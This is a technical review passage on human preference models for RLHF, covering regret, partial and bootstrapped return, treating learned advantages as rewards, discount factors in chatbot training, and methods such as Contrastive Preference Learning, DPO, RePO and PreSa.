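Nothing in the delivery task depended on chance, so good decisions always led to good outcomes, and the study could not show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes regret from the *change in expected return*, which is partial return plus V*(end) minus V*(start). In a task without chance, this equals regret with the sign reversed, so the human data support both models equally. In the lottery, the change in expected return is +998 for a winner and −2 for a loser, but both have the same regret.

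Both quantities use optimal values, so both models assume that people know what the best behaviour would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example in which this assumption fails. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the far side of a grid, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers segments in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that uses the real grid, and is designed as if the person understood it too, will infer a large reward for going left and send the robot into the wall.

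Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the person's own estimate of the future, right or wrong, to the partial return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

The computer learns the rewards separately from the estimates V and uses only the rewards to train the agent. In the treasure example, the mistaken belief becomes part of V and the rewards stay correct. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if some reward function describes the person's goals and the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

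The evidence for bootstrapped return comes from simulations. On a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal, only one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. They recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons for a reasonably accurate estimate. The method also works if people judge by partial return, since V can then be zero everywhere. It fails, as the other models do, if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the task.

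Knox and colleagues had tried a similar model on their human data, using optimal values instead of personal estimates. The regret model matched or beat it at every data set size. Knox and colleagues' fitted weights also suggest that people take some account of the starting point. Bootstrapped return omits the starting point, although Marklund and Van Roy note that they could easily add a term for it.

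In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume that a person judges a segment by adding its discounted rewards to a rough estimate of what the agent's current policy will earn afterwards. Suppose an agent ends a segment next to its goal but has repeatedly walked past the goal before. Under the regret model, the segment gets full credit for ending close to the goal, because an optimal agent would now finish. A person who has noticed the habit would give it less credit under the *SP3O* model.

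This seems easier than knowing the best policy, since a viewer can learn an agent's habits by watching it. But the experiments used simulated robots and a language model, and computers supplied all the preferences. The results therefore show that the learning method can work but don't establish whether people judge this way.

### Changing how people answer

Another approach is to choose a preference model and get people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery task, in a study they have since revised. They taught everyone the same rewards and tested three ways of changing how people used those rewards to compare segments.

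In one experiment, participants saw the partial return or regret of each segment next to it. Calculating these values requires knowing the true rewards, so the experiment could only show whether people can be influenced. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. The third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The team also repeated the training experiment, but had participants train on the delivery van and then judge the flights of a spaceship with different rewards.

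The table shows whether answers fitted the intended model better than the control group's answers did.

| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Rewording the question | 9 | slightly (p < 0.05) | slightly, not significant |

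Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than partial-return trainees' answers fitted partial return. The team suggests teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

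The p-values probably make the results from the small groups look more certain than they are. The tests treated each answer as a separate observation, but in the training experiments each person gave up to 50 answers.

Better agreement with a model usually led to better policies. In the delivery task, however, people trained in partial return followed it closely, yet the reward functions learned from their answers did worse than those from the control group. The team attributes this to partial return's identifiability problems. If so, people can follow a model closely without giving the information needed to learn a good reward function.

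A final experiment added chance to the task, so regret and the change in expected return were no longer the same. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, which was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. One group answered the question about decision-making. Another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the team meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question significantly moved people towards its intended model, and the second significantly moved them towards regret instead.

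Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions. In the lottery example, a computer would learn from judgements of outcomes that winning is better than losing, and from judgements of decisions not to buy a ticket.

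## When a learned advantage function is used as a reward, and what this says about RLHF

Most RLHF systems assume that people judge by partial return, and many of these systems work well even though the delivery study suggests that people judge by regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues propose that this is because standard RLHF learns optimal advantages without its users noticing, and because using these advantages as rewards often does little damage.

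Both preference models have the same form:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σg(σ₁) − Σg(σ₂))

Each sum runs over the steps of a segment. The function g is the reward under the partial return model and the optimal advantage A* under the regret model. If people judge by regret, the fitting procedure produces an estimate of A*, even if its users call it a reward. Standard RLHF then trains a policy to maximise the sum of g over time. Someone who knew that g was an advantage function would skip this training and act greedily, picking the action with the highest g in each state.

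### Why exact advantages do no harm

Suppose the estimate is perfect. A* is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others, so an agent that receives it as a reward can never have a return above 0. An agent that always takes the best action has a return of exactly 0. The best possible return from every state is therefore 0, and the Bellman equation shrinks to

Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

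When the optimal advantage function is used as the reward, the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run, and it is the same action that was best in the original task. Knox and colleagues prove that greedy choices are optimal under any reward function whose maximum in every state is 0. The discount factor doesn't affect which action is best, because it multiplies the optimal value of the next state, which is always 0.

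Using A* as a reward is the same as potential-based shaping with V*, so it should also speed up learning. In 100 random gridworlds, Q-learning was fastest with exact advantages, slower with advantages estimated from 100,000 artificial preferences, and slowest with the true reward. But even the fastest run was unnecessary, since the agent could have chosen the best action directly from g.

### How estimation errors do harm

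The maximum estimated advantage will rarely be exactly 0 in every state. This doesn't affect a greedy agent, because it only compares actions within one state, but an agent that sums the values over time can accumulate the same small error repeatedly.

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −0.025 and the agent is next to its goal. The exact advantages are 0 for finishing, −0.05 for stepping back, and 0 for stepping forward again. Suppose also that the learned estimates are correct, except that stepping forward again is estimated at 0.1. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated advantage finishes, because 0 is more than −0.05. An agent that treats the estimates as rewards and maximises their undiscounted sum steps back and forth forever, because each round trip adds 0.05. With a discount factor γ, a round trip adds −0.05 + 0.1γ, so the agent still circles whenever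 γ is above 0.5.

If every loop has a negative sum instead, an undiscounted agent will always end the task, even when the true rewards favour continuing forever. The sign of the highest loop sum should therefore predict whether greedy choice or return maximisation does better. When that sum is positive, return maximisation should do worse in tasks that ought to end and may do better in those that ought to continue. When it is negative, the reverse should hold.

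Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 90 gridworlds of three to ten cells. In 60 of them the best policy ends the task, and in the other 30 it never does. The team varied the number of preferences, the segment length and whether the preferences contained noise, for 1,080 runs in all. Greedy choice and return maximisation performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these differences were in the predicted direction. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal.

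The mistake therefore made no difference in 93 per cent of runs, though the tasks were tiny and a computer generated all the preferences from the regret model. The prediction is also of limited use to a designer, because nobody has worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given case.

One possible repair is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates for that state, making the maximum 0. This removed every difference between the two methods in the 90 gridworlds. But Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can ruin the result if people judge by partial return after all. In the earlier gridworld, where every move has a reward of −1, the subtraction would turn all rewards into 0, so reaching the goal would no longer improve the agent's return.

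To determine the unknown constant in the estimates, they prefer to include segments that run past the end of the task. They make this possible by adding an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the task ends and cannot leave, and where every step has a reward of 0. In 30 random gridworlds, including these segments moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, and policies trained to maximise return improved greatly. Greedy policies hardly changed, as expected.

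The remedy was only partial, because the maximum still differed from 0 and agents could still have an arbitrary bias towards ending or continuing a task. Knox and colleagues suspect this bias is one reason researchers often make every task last a fixed number of steps, as Christiano's group did in 2017.

### Language models and the discount factor

The same argument applies to how developers trained chatbots as of 2023, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the model's whole reply. People compare replies to the same prompt, so each segment is a single step.

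The discount factor does not affect the partial return of a single step, so the preferences contain no information about how much the person cares about later turns. Developers then train the model to maximise the score of each reply on its own, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues object that developers do not explain this choice, and that it makes little sense for a conversation with many turns, where rewards should add up.

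Under the regret model, a discount factor of 0 needs no defence. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the chatbot can either guess what the user means or ask for clarification. If the score is a reward, asking may deserve a low score because it does not yet help the user, and a model trained with a discount factor of 0 will learn to guess. But if the score is an advantage, it already includes the value of the better answer that clarification makes possible, so picking the reply with the highest score is correct and the training code does not need to change.

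This reading depends on people judging replies by what they lead to. The team presents that as a hypothesis in the slides for its 2024 conference talk, suggesting that engineers have been applying the regret model without knowing it. Knox and colleagues ran no experiments with language models, and their evidence about human judgement comes from the delivery task. If annotators reward whatever is most immediately satisfying, the trained chatbot will still tend to guess, whether its developers call the score a reward or an advantage.

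The argument concerns the turns of a conversation, not the *tokens*, or pieces of words, that make up each reply. There are too many possible replies to compare them all, so the model builds one token by token. For InstructGPT, OpenAI treated this as a separate reinforcement learning task, with a reward of 0 for every token until the last, which received the score for the whole reply. The user does nothing while the model generates tokens, so this task is only a way to find a high-scoring reply. Knox and colleagues take no position on whether it is a good way, and it works the same whether the final score is a reward or an advantage.

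For single replies, then, the critique changes the interpretation of RLHF but not the algorithm. The slides contain this concession in almost those words. The critique has practical consequences when people compare longer stretches of conversation. With a discount factor of 0, the partial return of three turns is r₀ + 0 × r₁ + 0 × r₂, so the preference model ignores every reply after the first. Two conversations that begin with the same reply would count as equally good even if one later went badly wrong. The regret model adds up the advantages of all three replies, which gives a different and more sensible algorithm.

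The interpretation also matters to anyone who wants a true reward function, for example so that a chatbot can learn from the long-term results of its conversations. The regret model offers a consistent way to learn one, but when Knox and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown how to do the calculations it requires for tasks as complex as dialogue.

Training on whole conversations still seemed to be uncommon in 2026. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in a 2026 revision of their study that most RLHF for language models concerns single-step decisions and that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely adopted multi-turn preferences. These researchers work mainly at universities, so they may not know what companies do internally.

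### Learning a policy directly from regret

Acting greedily is easy in a gridworld with four moves, but a robot arm has a continuous range of movements to search. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, including Knox and Niekum, 2023) removed the need for this search by learning the policy itself.

The method relies on *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then takes better actions more often, instead of always taking the best one, and its probabilities reveal the advantages:

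A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s. With α = 1, an action the policy takes 80 per cent of the time has an advantage of about −0.22, and one it takes 10 per cent of the time has an advantage of about −2.3. Under this definition, even the best action has a slightly negative advantage unless the policy always takes it.

Hejna and colleagues put this expression into the regret model. If σ⁺ is the segment that the person preferred and σ⁻ the other one, the loss is

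loss(π) = −Σ log logistic(S(σ⁺) − S(σ⁻)), where S(σ) = α Σγᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The computer adjusts the policy so that the actions in preferred segments become more probable relative to those in rejected ones, without learning a reward function or using a reinforcement learning algorithm. The constant-shift problem also disappears, because adding a constant to every advantage would stop the action probabilities in each state from adding up to 1.

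The method provably finds the best policy when given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, but with limited data many policies can have the same loss. Suppose people compare only two of three actions and prefer each half the time. A policy that takes the three actions with probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 per cent fits these preferences perfectly, but so does one with 10, 10 and 80 per cent, which usually takes the action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore give less weight to the rejected segment's sum in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the behaviour in the data.

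*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models without a separate reward model, is a special case of this method. In this case, segments are one step long, both start from the same prompt, and the conversation ends after the reply. The advantage of a reply is then its reward minus V*(s). V*(s) is the same for both replies, so it cancels out, and partial return and regret make identical predictions. DPO also measures the policy's probabilities relative to those of a reference model, usually the language model before this training.

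### Results with simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The segments were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A computer labelled them by regret, using estimates from an expert policy.

The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward function under the partial return model and then trained a policy on it. Because the preference labels were based on regret, P-IQL was in effect using advantages as rewards, so the experiment tested that mistake on much harder tasks than the gridworlds. With one comparison for every two segments, Contrastive Preference Learning did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when the input was a numerical description of the scene, but when the input was camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks.

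The method outperformed P-IQL by more when the computer ranked every segment against every other. With these rankings, it did better on four tasks and tied on one when learning from images. But ranking 2,500 segments this way takes about 3.1 million comparisons, far more than people could reasonably supply. Training from images also took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and the networks had less than a quarter as many parameters. These savings, and perhaps some of the performance gains, come from replacing reinforcement learning with a simpler procedure, so they are not evidence about how people judge.

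Results with real human preferences were mixed. The team used existing data sets for simulated walking and hopping robots, each with only 100 or 500 human comparisons. To get more labels, the team first trained a separate model to predict the person's choices, then added that model's predictions to the data. The table gives the scores, where higher is better. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward function first.

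| Task and data | Contrastive Preference Learning | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert behaviour | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, recorded during training | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, including expert behaviour | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, recorded during training | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the result in the second row was poor because the preferences came from one person following rules decided in advance, and so may not have reflected regret. The method also requires the person's discount factor, which would be hard for people to communicate, and long segments use a lot of computer memory. Hejna and colleagues saw chatbots as a promising use because the loss can cover several turns, but in 2023 they knew of no multi-turn preference data for language models.

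### Later methods based on regret

Later work has applied regret to language models, but only within a single reply. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat each reply as a series of steps, as in a worked solution to a maths problem. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares that continuation with what the writer could have done instead.

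Their method, RePO, defines regret as V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that wrote the text. The original definition uses Q*, which assumes optimal behaviour after the step. Under RePO, a good step has higher regret if μ was likely to continue badly. The resulting score has one part that matches DPO and another that depends on how far the rest of the text departs from what the best policy would write.

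Kim and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. They tested each model on five maths tests, and RePO beat DPO in eight of the ten comparisons. On the MATH test, the larger model scored 66 per cent after RePO, 57 per cent after DPO, and 67 per cent after KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of gains and losses. KTO beat RePO on all five tests with the larger model. In a separate experiment on general chat, with about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs, RePO again did better than DPO, while KTO and RePO each won some of the tests.

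The team also paired correct solutions with copies that had their endings cut off, and labelled the copies as worse. Adding 30,000 of these pairs raised DPO's score on an easier maths test by 3 to 5 percentage points but barely changed RePO's, which was still higher. This suggests that RePO already treats unfinished solutions as worse. The training used no human preferences, so the results support RePO as a training method but don't show that people judge by regret.

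*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends Contrastive Preference Learning to tasks where some behaviour is dangerous. In its method, PreSa, a person compares segments by how well the agent does its task and separately marks each segment as safe or unsafe. PreSa minimises the contrastive loss while requiring the policy, on average, to make safe segments sufficiently probable and unsafe ones sufficiently improbable. When a policy breaks this constraint, PreSa automatically gives safety more weight.

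In simulations, PreSa stayed within the safety limit on 14 of the 17 tasks for which Gong and colleagues list results. A competing method that first learned separate models of reward and danger did so on at most five, though it earned more reward on average. A computer generated the preferences from summed rewards, so these results do not test the regret model either.

A smaller experiment used human feedback on simulated driving at an intersection and in a U-turn. People rated 85 per cent of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 77 per cent for Contrastive Preference Learning trained on overall preferences and 63 per cent for the method with separate models. They also preferred how PreSa completed the tasks. Each method had at most 30 drives per task, so the gap between 85 and 77 per cent could easily be due to chance.
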